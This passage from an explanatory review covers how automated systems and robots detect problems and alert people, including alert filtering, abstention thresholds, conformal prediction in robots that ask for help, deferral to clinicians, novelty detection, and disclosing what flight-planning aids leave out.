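| Adversarial activity | Hostile vehicles approach a unit |
| Projected violation, opportunity or adversarial activity | A robot is so far behind schedule that it will miss its deadline |
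| Contingency plan | Enemy activity at a chosen point triggers a prepared response |
| System problem | Data from the sensors stop arriving |
| Reporting requirement | A robot sees a fire, which its instructions say to report |

A vehicle at a missing bridge needs an alert that predicts failure before it happens. Wilkins and colleagues describe a robot that must reach a location by a set time and keeps falling further behind. At some point before the deadline, the monitor can predict with acceptable certainty that the robot will miss it. However, they left most failure prediction to future work, partly because predicting movement over detailed terrain took too much computing. The army assistant's schedule alert therefore meant that a unit had already missed a time in the plan.

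### The value of an alert

Many detected deviations don't justify interrupting the person. Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information (how useful a fact is for making decisions) from the value of an alert (how useful it is to draw the person's attention to that fact now). Information has no value if the person already has it, and a valuable fact may not justify an alert if the person is busy with something more urgent. An alert can also be worth more than the information in it, for example if a monitor reminds a commander of an old fact just before a decision that depends on it.

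The army assistant sorts alerts into four priority levels, using rules based on the advice of military experts. When events are moving fast, it can show only the highest level. It doesn't calculate each alert's value with a formula, because nobody could list all of a commander's options and put a number on each outcome.

If a unit drifts from 150 metres off its route to 160 and then 170, a simple monitor would issue a new alert each time. After issuing an alert, the army assistant holds back others of the same type about the same object for 90 seconds if they concern hostile forces and 120 seconds if they concern friendly ones. After that, it repeats the alert only if the deviation has grown significantly or the threat has become stronger or closer, and usually at a lower priority. It also merges related alerts about several subordinate units into one about their parent unit. After 12 minutes,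 an old alert no longer prevents a new one, since the person may have forgotten it.

These rules assume that the person has taken in every recent alert, because the assistant infers what the person knows almost entirely from the history of alerts. If a commander misses an alert during an explosion, the assistant treats the alert as known and doesn't repeat it, even though the commander needs it repeated.

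### What the two evaluations measured

Wilkins and colleagues tested the army assistant on two scenarios in a detailed military simulator. The harder one lasted 13.5 hours, of which they simulated the last 90 minutes in full detail. In those 90 minutes, more than 45,000 events reached the assistant's filter and about 13,000 got through. The battalion commander's assistant produced 73 alerts from these, an average of one every 74 seconds. It had produced only five in the previous 12 hours. Over the same 90 minutes, a company's assistant produced 36 alerts and a platoon's produced seven. Alerts appeared within two seconds of the relevant report, and the users had asked for them within five seconds.

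The developers and their military experts judged that the assistant should have withheld fewer than 10 per cent of its alerts, and none of the highest-priority ones. For the battalion's 78 alerts, that would be seven at most. This filtering is impressive, but the judges were not independent, because the main evaluators had also worked on the project. The percentage also covers only the alerts issued, not any situations the assistant missed. The judges thought the assistant had caught every important situation, but they did not report how many there were.

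Wilkins and colleagues contrast their result with that of a children's intensive care unit, where 86 per cent of alarms were false. The two figures measure different things, because an alert can be true and still unwanted. The researchers had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would harm a user's performance, and they did not measure whether the assistant improved anyone's decisions.

The figure is also weak evidence about obstructed goals in particular. Of the battalion's 78 alerts, only three concerned the schedule and two concerned units out of position, while 33 concerned hostile forces near a friendly unit, so a monitor could do well on this test and still be poor at judging whether a unit will arrive on time.

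Adapting the software to robots took about one person-week. Each robot ran its own assistant, which served both the human controller and the robot's navigation. After tests in simulation, two real robots searched for and pursued two others. The assistant covered nine types of event, including a robot that was stuck, moving away from its next waypoint or no longer reporting, and it detected events within a second. By default, it treated a robot as out of contact after five seconds of silence. It had to allow for harmless delays, because a stationary robot may be waiting for a satellite fix and a turning robot gets no closer to its waypoint.

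Some events required alerting the human and the machine at different times. When a robot lost sight of its target, its navigation software needed an alert immediately so that it could search. The human controller didn't need one unless the search went on for some time. The developers again judged that the assistant had caught all the important situations. They gave no percentage of unwanted alerts for the robots, so the 10 per cent figure comes only from the army scenario.

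### The missing bridge with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the projection that the army assistant lacked. Suppose the vehicle from the guide by McDermott and colleagues must drive 12 km to its target within 40 minutes. At 24 km/h, or two and a half minutes per kilometre, it should arrive after 30 minutes, with 10 to spare. The missing bridge is 6 km along the route. The only other crossing is on a road that branches off at the 2 km mark, and the target is 13 km from that junction by that road.

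If the vehicle took the branch the first time it reached it, it would drive 15 km in all and arrive on time, after 37.5 minutes. Each kilometre it drives past the branch towards the bridge adds two kilometres to the trip, because it has to drive back. At 24 km/h it can drive 16 km before the deadline, so it can go only half a kilometre past the branch and still arrive on time. It reaches that point after 6 minutes 15 seconds, and nothing on board shows that anything is wrong.

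Suppose its camera can recognise the gap from 200 metres away. The vehicle then recognises it after 14 minutes 30 seconds, 5.8 km along the route. It must go back 3.8 km and then drive 13 km, which takes another 42 minutes, so it will arrive 16.5 minutes late. To arrive on time, it would have to average almost 40 km/h for the rest of the trip. The vehicle can't predict from its own sensors that it will be late until it recognises the gap, and even then it needs a map that shows the other crossing.

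| What the monitor uses | When it can report the problem | Time left before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, map and deadline | 14 min 30 s | 25 min 30 s |
| Distance left on the planned route and normal speed | just after 25 min | just under 15 min |
| A schedule check with 30 seconds' tolerance | 40 min 30 s | none |

In the middle row, the vehicle stops at the gap and the monitor has no information about the bridge. The remaining 6 km would normally take 15 minutes, so until minute 25 the monitor calculates that the vehicle can still arrive on time.

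Suppose the operator has a second vehicle that could reach the target in 22.5 minutes. After the earliest warning, the operator has three minutes to read the message, decide and send the second vehicle. After either later warning, that vehicle can't arrive in time. A report from a drone that saw the gap in the first six minutes would be better still, because the first vehicle could take the branch and no goal would be obstructed.

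The earliest warning also depends on the plan including the deadline. If the operator had entered only a destination, the software would have nothing to report, because the vehicle could still get there.

### When progress is hard to appraise

Many real tasks lack the known distance and fixed deadline that make this arithmetic possible. In *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008) examine what people and machines need to judge how a shared task is going. They argue that a machine may have very detailed data about its internal state but usually can't work out what that state implies for the rest of the task.

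People often judge progress by landmarks, which are things that should have appeared by now if all is well. A driver who expected to cross a certain bridge on the way to a hotel, and hasn't, begins to suspect a wrong turn. Knowing what to expect requires experience of the task or a sufficiently detailed plan. When someone asks a language-model agent for "a better report", as people now do, there may be no such landmark. The agent can count pages or completed steps, but neither count measures improvement in the report.

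Deadlines can also be vague. One author of a scientific paper may be unable to start writing until another has analysed the data, so the date by which she needs the analysis depends on how much writing is left. A photograph of a battlefield goes out of date much sooner than a geological survey of the same ground. If a system delivers the photograph after the troops have moved, it has completed its task too late for the photograph to be useful.

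Even with plenty of data, observers can disagree about progress because they are watching different things. Feltovich and colleagues give the example of Kosovo before an outbreak of ethnic violence. United Nations officers saw displaced Serbs returning and more people from minorities joining the police. At the same time, the elected assembly was marginalising its minority members, and tensions were close to breaking point. All of these were reasonable things to measure, but an automated monitor whose plan included only the encouraging ones would have reported progress.

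The goal may change during the work. An emergency can make the original task unimportant, or part of the operation can fail so badly that people abandon their original aim. If nobody updates the plan in the software, the monitor will keep measuring progress towards the old goal. It may interrupt people about delays that no longer matter and give them no information about the new goal. People therefore have to report an irrelevant goal to the software, just as the software has to report one to them, because they are often the ones who know that the goal has changed.

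An agent can also misjudge its own progress. Feltovich and colleagues describe a traveller who turns the wrong way out of an airport restroom just before his flight closes. He notices quickly and walks back at a normal pace, but he would have hurried if he had noticed later. A robot with a faulty position estimate has more trouble noticing such a mistake, because it may use the same estimate both to steer and to measure its progress. If it does, it will report the wrong progress with confidence. An independent landmark could expose the error, or a teammate could notice the robot going the wrong way, as Kaminka and Tambe's pilots were meant to.

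Feltovich and colleagues applied some of these duties in a field exercise in which two people and seven robots surveyed a port and then searched for an intruder. Software policies required a robot to tell whoever had requested an action when it completed, abandoned or failed at that action, and to tell its teammates when the team's goal no longer applied. If a commander overrode the lieutenant and gave a robot a new task, the robot had to inform the lieutenant, who would otherwise have seen it leave without explanation. The policies did not require a robot to report success when a person was steering it directly and could see the result.

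The exercise demonstrated the policies, but Feltovich and colleagues did not measure how much the reports helped. They also wanted robots to report that they were struggling or delayed, but left this for later work. A vehicle that finds the bridge missing and turns back towards the other crossing has not completed, abandoned or failed its task, so under a policy that covers only those outcomes, it could drive the whole detour without reporting the delay.

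## Recognising an input or task the system cannot handle

If a vehicle's camera software classifies the gap left by a missing bridge as road, the vehicle has no obstacle to report. Every automated system has a competence boundary, the limit of the inputs and conditions it can handle reliably. Designers can write that boundary down in advance and check for it. They can also make the system look for inputs that differ from its training data, or abstain (decline to answer or act) when its confidence is low.

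### Checks against a declared boundary

The simplest checks are on sensor readings. Software compares each reading with limits set by an engineer, such as the range of possible values, how fast the quantity can change, and how old a reading can be before it is stale. If the outside temperature appears to jump by 40 degrees in a second, the software marks the reading as invalid. But a sensor stuck at a plausible value can pass all of these checks.

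A cross-check can catch the stuck sensor by comparing measurements that ought to agree. Suppose two sensors measure the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air, and one reads 4 degrees while the other reads 21. If the tolerance is 5 degrees, the software flags a disagreement, but it can't identify the faulty sensor. If a third sensor reads 5 degrees, the software can discard the 21. This fails when two sensors break in the same way, because the software then discards the correct reading. MCAS on the 737 MAX relied on a single sensor and made no such comparison. A cross-check can also compare different quantities. After the Air Transat flight, Portugal's investigators wanted a warning that would compare the fuel on board with the fuel used.

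A system can have working sensors and still be unable to cope with its surroundings. Makers of driving automation therefore state an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering society SAE, defines this as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include the weather, place, time of day and type of road or traffic. The domain is specific to a particular vehicle, so changing the vehicle's sensors can change its domain.

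For example, a manufacturer might limit a system to dry motorways in daylight. The vehicle then checks its clock, map and rain sensor against these conditions and raises a flag if any is not met. Drivers can learn these rules, and engineers can audit them.

But the vehicle must be able to measure each condition. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) specifies how to classify operating conditions and describe a domain. Its final draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), explicitly excludes requirements for monitoring those conditions. A maker could therefore describe a domain correctly and still sell a vehicle that can't detect when it has left that domain. The American Eagle crew had a similar problem because their ice detector was unreliable.

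Someone also has to think of each condition in advance. A cow on a dry motorway at noon violates none of the conditions in the example, so the vehicle needs some other way to detect that it may be in a situation it cannot handle.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Many classifiers also calculate a probability for each class, and a system can treat the highest probability as its confidence and abstain when that confidence falls below a threshold. C.-K. Chow worked out where to set the threshold in a 1957 paper on machines that recognise characters.

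Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, since that is the chance of being wrong. Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives in an equivalent form, is to abstain when:

1 − p > c

Here c is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If a misread postcode costs £2 and sorting a letter by hand costs 10p, c is 0.05, so the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.95. If sorting by hand costs 50p, c is 0.25 and the threshold falls to 0.75.

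*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of cases that a system answers, and risk as its average loss on those cases. The table shows the trade-off between them for an invented batch of 1,000 letters.

| Lowest confidence at which the machine answers | Letters answered | Errors | Error rate among those answered | Total cost at 10p a letter by hand | Total cost at 50p |
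|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | £160 | £160 |
| 0.75 | 850 | 34 | 4% | £83 | £143 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1% | £52 | £212 |

The system that declines the most cases makes the fewest errors, but it is the most expensive choice when people's time costs more. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers. *A Physics-Informed Neuro-Fuzzy Framework for Quantum Error Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier result by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When it answered, their system left the correct label out of its five best guesses 2 per cent of the time, but it answered for only 60 per cent of the images.

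Chow's rule also requires p to be the true probability. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, it is right in 80 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 0.8. Suppose the postcode reader is overconfident and gets only 80 per cent of letters right when its confidence is 0.95. Each of those answers has an expected cost of 40p, so the machine should have passed the letters to a person at 10p each.

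Calibration alone isn't enough either. The machine in the table gets 92 per cent of the letters right overall. If it gave every letter a confidence of 0.92, it would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't use those scores to choose which letters to pass on.

Chow's rule also assigns a fixed penalty to abstention, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out, but the harm from abstaining depends on what the person does next. An experiment in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gave clinicians simulated patients with acute respiratory failure and an AI's separate predictions for three possible causes. In one condition, the system withheld potentially harmful predictions and told the clinician that it had abstained. This reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians more often failed to give a treatment that the patient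 needed. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises the finding more starkly: clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments after an abstention than with no model at all. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment also assumed that the system could identify the harmful predictions, which a real system would do imperfectly.

### Conformal prediction and the KnowNo robot

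Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses probabilities, even badly calibrated ones, to produce a set of options. The set contains the correct option at a rate the designer chooses, provided the designer has enough examples with known answers. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied the method to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In their example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

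The KnowNo planner has a language model propose four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E for anything not listed. It then presents the list to the language model as a multiple-choice question and records the probability of each letter. Before using the robot, people label the correct option in a set of similar scenarios, called the calibration set. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability of its correct option, so a high score means that the model assigned the correct option a low probability.

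Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the designer will accept a 10 per cent error rate. The threshold is the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest. If that score is 0.7, the planner keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the three options for a new instruction have probabilities of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11, the planner keeps the first two and the robot asks the person to choose. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the planner keeps only the first and the robot carries it out. If no option reaches 0.3, the robot can't proceed on its own either.

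If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being in the first 90, in which case the language model gives the correct option a probability of at least 0.3. The 90 per cent chance does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model raises the threshold score, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

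The 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 99 cases, the rate for one set typically differs from 90 per cent by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that their target would hold with 99 per cent probability. For tasks with several steps, they scored each scenario by its least confident correct step.

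The KnowNo study compared KnowNo with a simpler planner that adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a fixed level. For the trials with physical robots, the researchers tuned the simpler planner to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo did.

| Task | Planner | Correct plans | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
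| | Simpler planner | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simpler planner | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | never |

The plans met their targets, which were 75 per cent for sorting food and 85 per cent for the kitchen. In simulations of three settings, with 200 trials per method in each, KnowNo came closest to its target overall. But the food-sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of its 50 trials, so a person had to stay nearby.

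The guarantee assumes that the robot has described the scene correctly and can carry out the step. These assumptions sometimes fail, so the kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly. The guarantee also assumes that the person gives the right answer. The robot can also be confidently wrong. If it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to the metal bowl, it puts the bowl in the microwave without asking, and a 10 per cent error target allows such errors in one case out of ten.

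When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the plans still met the kitchen target but the help rate rose to 86 per cent. Later work has therefore concentrated on cutting unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further so that a single option remains more often, and reports substantially lower help rates. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model list what the person might have meant, with a probability for each, then uses these to calculate the probabilities of the actions. It also reports fewer questions. Both keep the conformal step, so they still need calibration cases that resemble the robot's later work.

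### Deferring when a person would do better

A low-confidence system gains nothing by asking a person who is even more likely to be wrong. Learning to defer addresses this by estimating how well both the system and the person will do on each case. In its simplest form, the system hands over a case when:

probability that the person is right − probability that the system is right > relative cost of the person's time

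Suppose that taking up a person's time is 0.05 times as bad as making an error. A system that is 70 per cent likely to be right about a case should keep it if the person is only 60 per cent likely to be right, although under Chow's rule the system would abstain. It should hand over a case if it is 92 per cent likely to be right and the person is 99 per cent likely to be right.

To learn these probabilities, the software needs past cases with the system's predictions, people's answers and the correct answers. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* lists the same data for CoDoC, a system that chooses between an AI's reading of a medical image and the clinicians' normal process. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that CoDoC cut false positives by 25 per cent on British mammograms, but only in a hypothetical exercise on existing records.

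Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, describe what they believe is the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real radiologists' readings. The test covered 14 findings on each of 324 chest X-rays, which radiologists had read both with and without an AI's help. The AI alone was right 92.0 per cent of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9 per cent, and the radiologists with the AI's help 92.3 per cent.

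The usual form of learning to defer, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0 per cent accuracy, no better than using the AI for everything. Sun and colleagues added a third option, deferring to a radiologist who is shown the AI's assessment. Accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent, with 38.2 per cent of cases going to a radiologist. The gain apparently came from deciding when the AI's advice would help a radiologist.

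This is a large improvement, but the data set is small. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their readings into one imaginary expert, who may be more reliable than the radiologist on duty. They also found gains on two larger collections of X-rays, but had to simulate the AI-assisted radiologists for those.

The program that chose the reader also reached 97.5 per cent when given only the name of the finding. It had learned which reader tends to do better on each type of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, and adding the image didn't improve its score. Such a program is useful for dividing up routine work, but it would treat an X-ray from a faulty machine like any other.

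Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of a simpler division of labour in live breast screening. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, because software had rated the rest as low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15 per cent, and the rate at which the clinic recalled patients for more tests rose by nearly as much. But if the software confidently rates an unusual cancer as low-risk, no radiologist reads that examination.

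### Inputs unlike the training data

High confidence does not always mean that an input is familiar. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide its probability between those two classes, even when the input is an aeroplane. If the aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat with almost complete confidence.

Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such inputs. One common method flags an input when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. Another uses the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a class. The software finds the centre of each class in the training data and flags a new image if it is too far from the nearest centre, allowing for how widely the training images are spread.

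Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures unfamiliarity. Low confidence means the classifier can't choose between its known classes, which also happens with an ordinary photograph containing two of them. A large distance means the features are unusual, but training doesn't push a network to learn features its task doesn't require. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the distance method separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance.

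They also tested confidence-based methods on 14 image classifiers, setting the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images passed too. A language classifier that was 96 per cent accurate on its own task did worse, passing more than 90 per cent of the examples from two other collections of text.

Adding an "anything else" class during training helps only with things that resemble the extra examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models with more varied training data generally do better, but even the largest they tested produced overlapping features for some familiar and unfamiliar images. Their results are strong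 evidence against relying on a narrow classifier's confidence to detect novelty, but weaker evidence about the most capable general models of 2026, which they did not test.

Conformal prediction has the same problem, because its guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose someone calibrates a robot in a home kitchen, where the cut-off is a probability of 0.3, and then moves it to a laboratory. In a third of its new tasks, the language model gives 0.9 to a wrong action and 0.05 to the right one, so the robot acts wrongly without asking, although its designer chose a 10 per cent error rate. The software keeps using the kitchen's cut-off, and nothing in the calculation reveals the change. A declared rule that the robot must stay in the kitchen would catch the move on the first day, as long as the robot can tell where it is.

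*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested a robot arm in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The arm's software turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, so there is no short list of options. The study calibrated a conformal threshold on the software's uncertainty to miss no more than 20 per cent of the steps at which the robot needed help. On familiar tasks the method missed about 18 per cent, within that limit, but about two-thirds of its requests for help were unnecessary and its overall accuracy was 48 per cent. The guarantee limited only the misses, so the method could meet it by asking for help far too often.

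Karli and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise patterns in how the uncertainty varied within each step, using a person's label for every step. It missed slightly more of the steps that needed help, about 22 per cent, but 80 per cent of its requests for help were justified and its accuracy was 89 per cent. When the researchers moved objects and introduced new ones, the conformal guarantee no longer applied and all the methods performed worse.

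However, uncertainty can remain informative in unfamiliar conditions. In one test, a version of the classifier trained only on the real arm did almost as well on very different simulated tasks as one trained on the simulation itself. This success was not guaranteed in advance, and Karli and colleagues could establish it only by labelling data from the new tasks. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares the two approaches on eye images from inside and outside the training domain, and calls uncertainty estimates a promising way to decide which cases to hand over.

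Robotics researchers now test for unfamiliar tasks more deliberately. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that estimates throughout a task how likely the robot is to fail, and tests it on tasks left out of training. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on that detector and focuses on conditions that change after calibration. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its detector's alarm threshold using successful runs of three tasks, then tests the detector on 350 runs of seven others. This is a fairer test than reusing the same tasks, but all ten come from one suite, so the seven may still be much more familiar than what the robot meets outside the laboratory.

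## Telling the person what a recommendation left out

A planning system can receive valid data, operate in the conditions its designers intended and still recommend a bad route because its model of the problem leaves out something important. For example, the cockpit assistant in the guide by McDermott and colleagues recommends a flight path without considering wind. Checks for faulty or unfamiliar inputs wouldn't catch this omission. Neither would a confidence estimate calculated from the same model, because that model doesn't include wind.

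Suppose the assistant compares routes of 1,500 and 1,560 nautical miles for an aircraft that flies at 450 knots. In still air the shorter route takes 200 minutes and the longer one 208, so the assistant recommends the shorter. But if the shorter route has a 50-knot headwind and the longer one a 30-knot tailwind, the times become 225 and 195 minutes, and the recommended route is half an hour slower. A pilot who knows that the assistant ignored the wind can look it up, but one who doesn't know sees an eight-minute advantage and has little reason to question it.

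Researchers call a decision aid brittle if it performs badly in situations its designers did not anticipate. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) point out in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Their research group tested this safeguard with airline flight planners.

### A program that treated forecasts as facts

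Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each pilot trained on one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version, and then worked through the same four cases.

In the third case, thunderstorms were scattered along the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and some were too high to fly over. The program could search for the shortest route that avoided forecast turbulence and rain, but it treated the forecast as certain. It therefore suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms, although summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two could have merged. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the program suggested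 a more sensible route to the west.

| Version | What the program did | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Calculated fuel, times and altitudes for routes the pilot drew | 1 of 10 |
| Constraints | Also searched for a route when the pilot asked | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | Also suggested the eastern route at the start | 4 of 10 |

These counts are weak evidence on their own. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for them, and if the versions made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 1 against 4 about 30 per cent of the time. One pilot also chose the eastern route without a suggestion from the computer. He picked each leg by looking only at the nearest storms and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole.

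The pilots' actions and comments while they worked are more informative. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out detailed routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the sketching group and three of the constraints group, so they were not just accepting whatever the computer offered. Several of them generated the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then took the computer's route by default and showed no sign of considering that the forecast for the storms beside it might be wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

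The first case shows more clearly how a suggestion can keep people from noticing an omission. All 30 pilots went north of a storm, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer chose its suggestion, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed further away. This difference was statistically significant. The sketchers had to pick each leg on an enlarged map, where they could see how close the direct path came to the forecast storm. This made them wonder whether the storm might move. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Most of the pilots who could get a computer route checked the finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine. All the routes were reasonable, so the suggestion did no harm in this case, but it removed the step at which pilots tended to question the forecast.

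People also leave things out. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm, into headwinds that made the flight about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display. Only one of the other 20 pilots went south. The program searched for the shortest route that avoided the bad weather, which led north, where the winds happened to be better. Removing the computer's suggestions would therefore have protected some pilots from the program's omission, but other pilots would have been more likely to overlook something themselves.

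Smith and colleagues later reported results for 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, using three versions of the planning tool. They concluded that a recommendation given early in a person's evaluation can influence how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. The timing of a disclosure therefore matters, because a note about the forecast that appears after a pilot has settled on a route may come too late to change how the pilot reads the weather map.

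It also matters whether the system gives information or an instruction. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots met icing in a simulator. One aid showed where ice was building up, and another told the pilot what to do about it. Both improved performance when they were right, but wrong instructions hurt performance more than wrong information did. A pilot who is shown where the ice is can compare that with how the aircraft is behaving, while an instruction gives the pilot much less to check.

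### Ways to disclose an omission

None of the three versions of the flight planner displayed a note about how it treated forecasts, so the experiment shows what can happen when an omission stays hidden, but it didn't measure how much a note would have helped. Designers could have disclosed the omission in several ways. The drawbacks in the table, and the reasons people might ignore each kind of disclosure, are partly inferences from how the pilots behaved.

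| Design | In the flight planner | Main cost | When people are likely to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing list of limits | The manual states that the program treats forecasts as certain | The user has to remember it | When the limit matters long after training |
| Note tied to the case | A message appears beside a route that passes close to a forecast storm | Designers must write and test a check for each omission | When it appears on almost every route |
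| Unused data on display | The screen shows how far recent storms strayed from their forecasts, marked "not used" | Space on the screen, and the user's time to interpret it | When the user doesn't open the display or can't read it |
| Critique of the person's plan | The pilot draws a route and the program comments on its distance from the storms | The person has to solve the problem first | When it often objects to sound plans |

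A standing list of a system's limits takes little effort to produce, and for some limits it is enough. McDermott and colleagues describe a system that has trouble distinguishing targets against blue-grey water, and recommend telling people about this limit when they first start using the system. They also describe a targeting system that is 98 per cent accurate in dry weather and 93 per cent accurate in rain. Its error rate is three and a half times as high in rain, but an operator who read those figures months ago may not think of them when the rain starts. If the system has a rain sensor, it could display the lower figure whenever it rains, so that the operator sees the limit alongside the cases it affects.

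Such a note is more useful if it includes the size of the possible effect. In the example with two routes, "wind not considered" leaves the pilot to work out whether wind matters. Even without wind data, the assistant can calculate how strong a headwind would cancel the shorter route's advantage. The longer route takes 208 minutes in still air, and the shorter one takes just as long with a headwind of about 17 knots, since 1,500 ÷ (450 − 17) is about 3.46 hours. The note could read, "Wind not considered. A headwind of 17 knots on this route would make the other one as fast." A pilot who expects 50 knots would then know that the recommendation is doubtful, and one who expects 5 could ignore the note. The note should also include the assumption that the air on the longer route is still.

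If the data are available and the calculation is well understood, adding wind to the model is better than telling the pilot it was left out. Disclosure is more useful when the data are missing or out of date, or when nobody knows how to model the factor well. Layton and colleagues thought in 1994 that reasoning about uncertain weather was in that last category. They proposed that the program either warn the pilot when a route might be too close to a developing problem or withhold the route. Withholding it would protect a pilot who never thinks about the forecast, but it would also give pilots less chance to learn what the program leaves out.

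They also proposed that the program show the best route in each general direction, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that a suggested route was poor.

Users may find it harder than expected to interpret the unused data a program displays. Some of the experienced pilots in the study could not read the wind's strength or direction from the charts. Others planned the beginning of a flight from the forecast weather when they needed the current weather, and seemed unaware of which one was on the screen. With a "not used" label, these pilots would have known that the program hadn't considered the data, but they would still have had to interpret the data themselves.

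### Letting the person solve the problem first

DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critiquing systems as programs that take a problem and the user's own partial or finished solution and produce a critique of that solution. These systems can work with limited knowledge, so they suit problems too open-ended for anyone to program a complete solution. For example, a program can detect that a pilot's route passes close to a storm without being able to plan the whole flight.

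Laboratory work on blood transfusion has tested the idea. Before a transfusion, medical technologists may need to identify antibodies in a patient's blood that would attack the donor's red cells. They mix the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose surface markers are known, and use the pattern of reactions to rule antibodies in or out. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used a critiquing system with technologists who had no decision support. Over four test cases, those using the system misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

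A result like that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compared the critique with no support, so it doesn't show whether a critique works better than giving the technologist an answer at the start. A 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber offers some indirect support for letting the person go first. As Mosier and colleagues summarise it, people controlling a simulated task did best when they assessed the situation and generated the options themselves, and automation only helped carry out the choice. When automation also guided the choice, it hindered their decisions or made them second-guess their own judgement.

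A critic can also have gaps. Suppose a program's rules assume that the patient has only one antibody, but the patient has two. If the technologist reports both, the program may flag the correct answer as an error. If the technologist finds only one, the program may give no warning, and the technologist may take that as approval. But the technologist has examined the reactions before the program responds, and so has some basis for disagreeing with it. A person who starts from the program's answer may not have looked closely at the reactions.

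This protection takes time and effort. The sketchers in the flight-planning study worked in a similar way, proposing routes while the program calculated the consequences. In the third case, one of them chose a route that used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western one, and two others needed six attempts to find a route they would accept. Laboratory staff can often fit in this kind of work more easily than a crew in the air, so critiquing suits tasks in which the person has time to produce a first solution.

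### Whether people use the disclosure well

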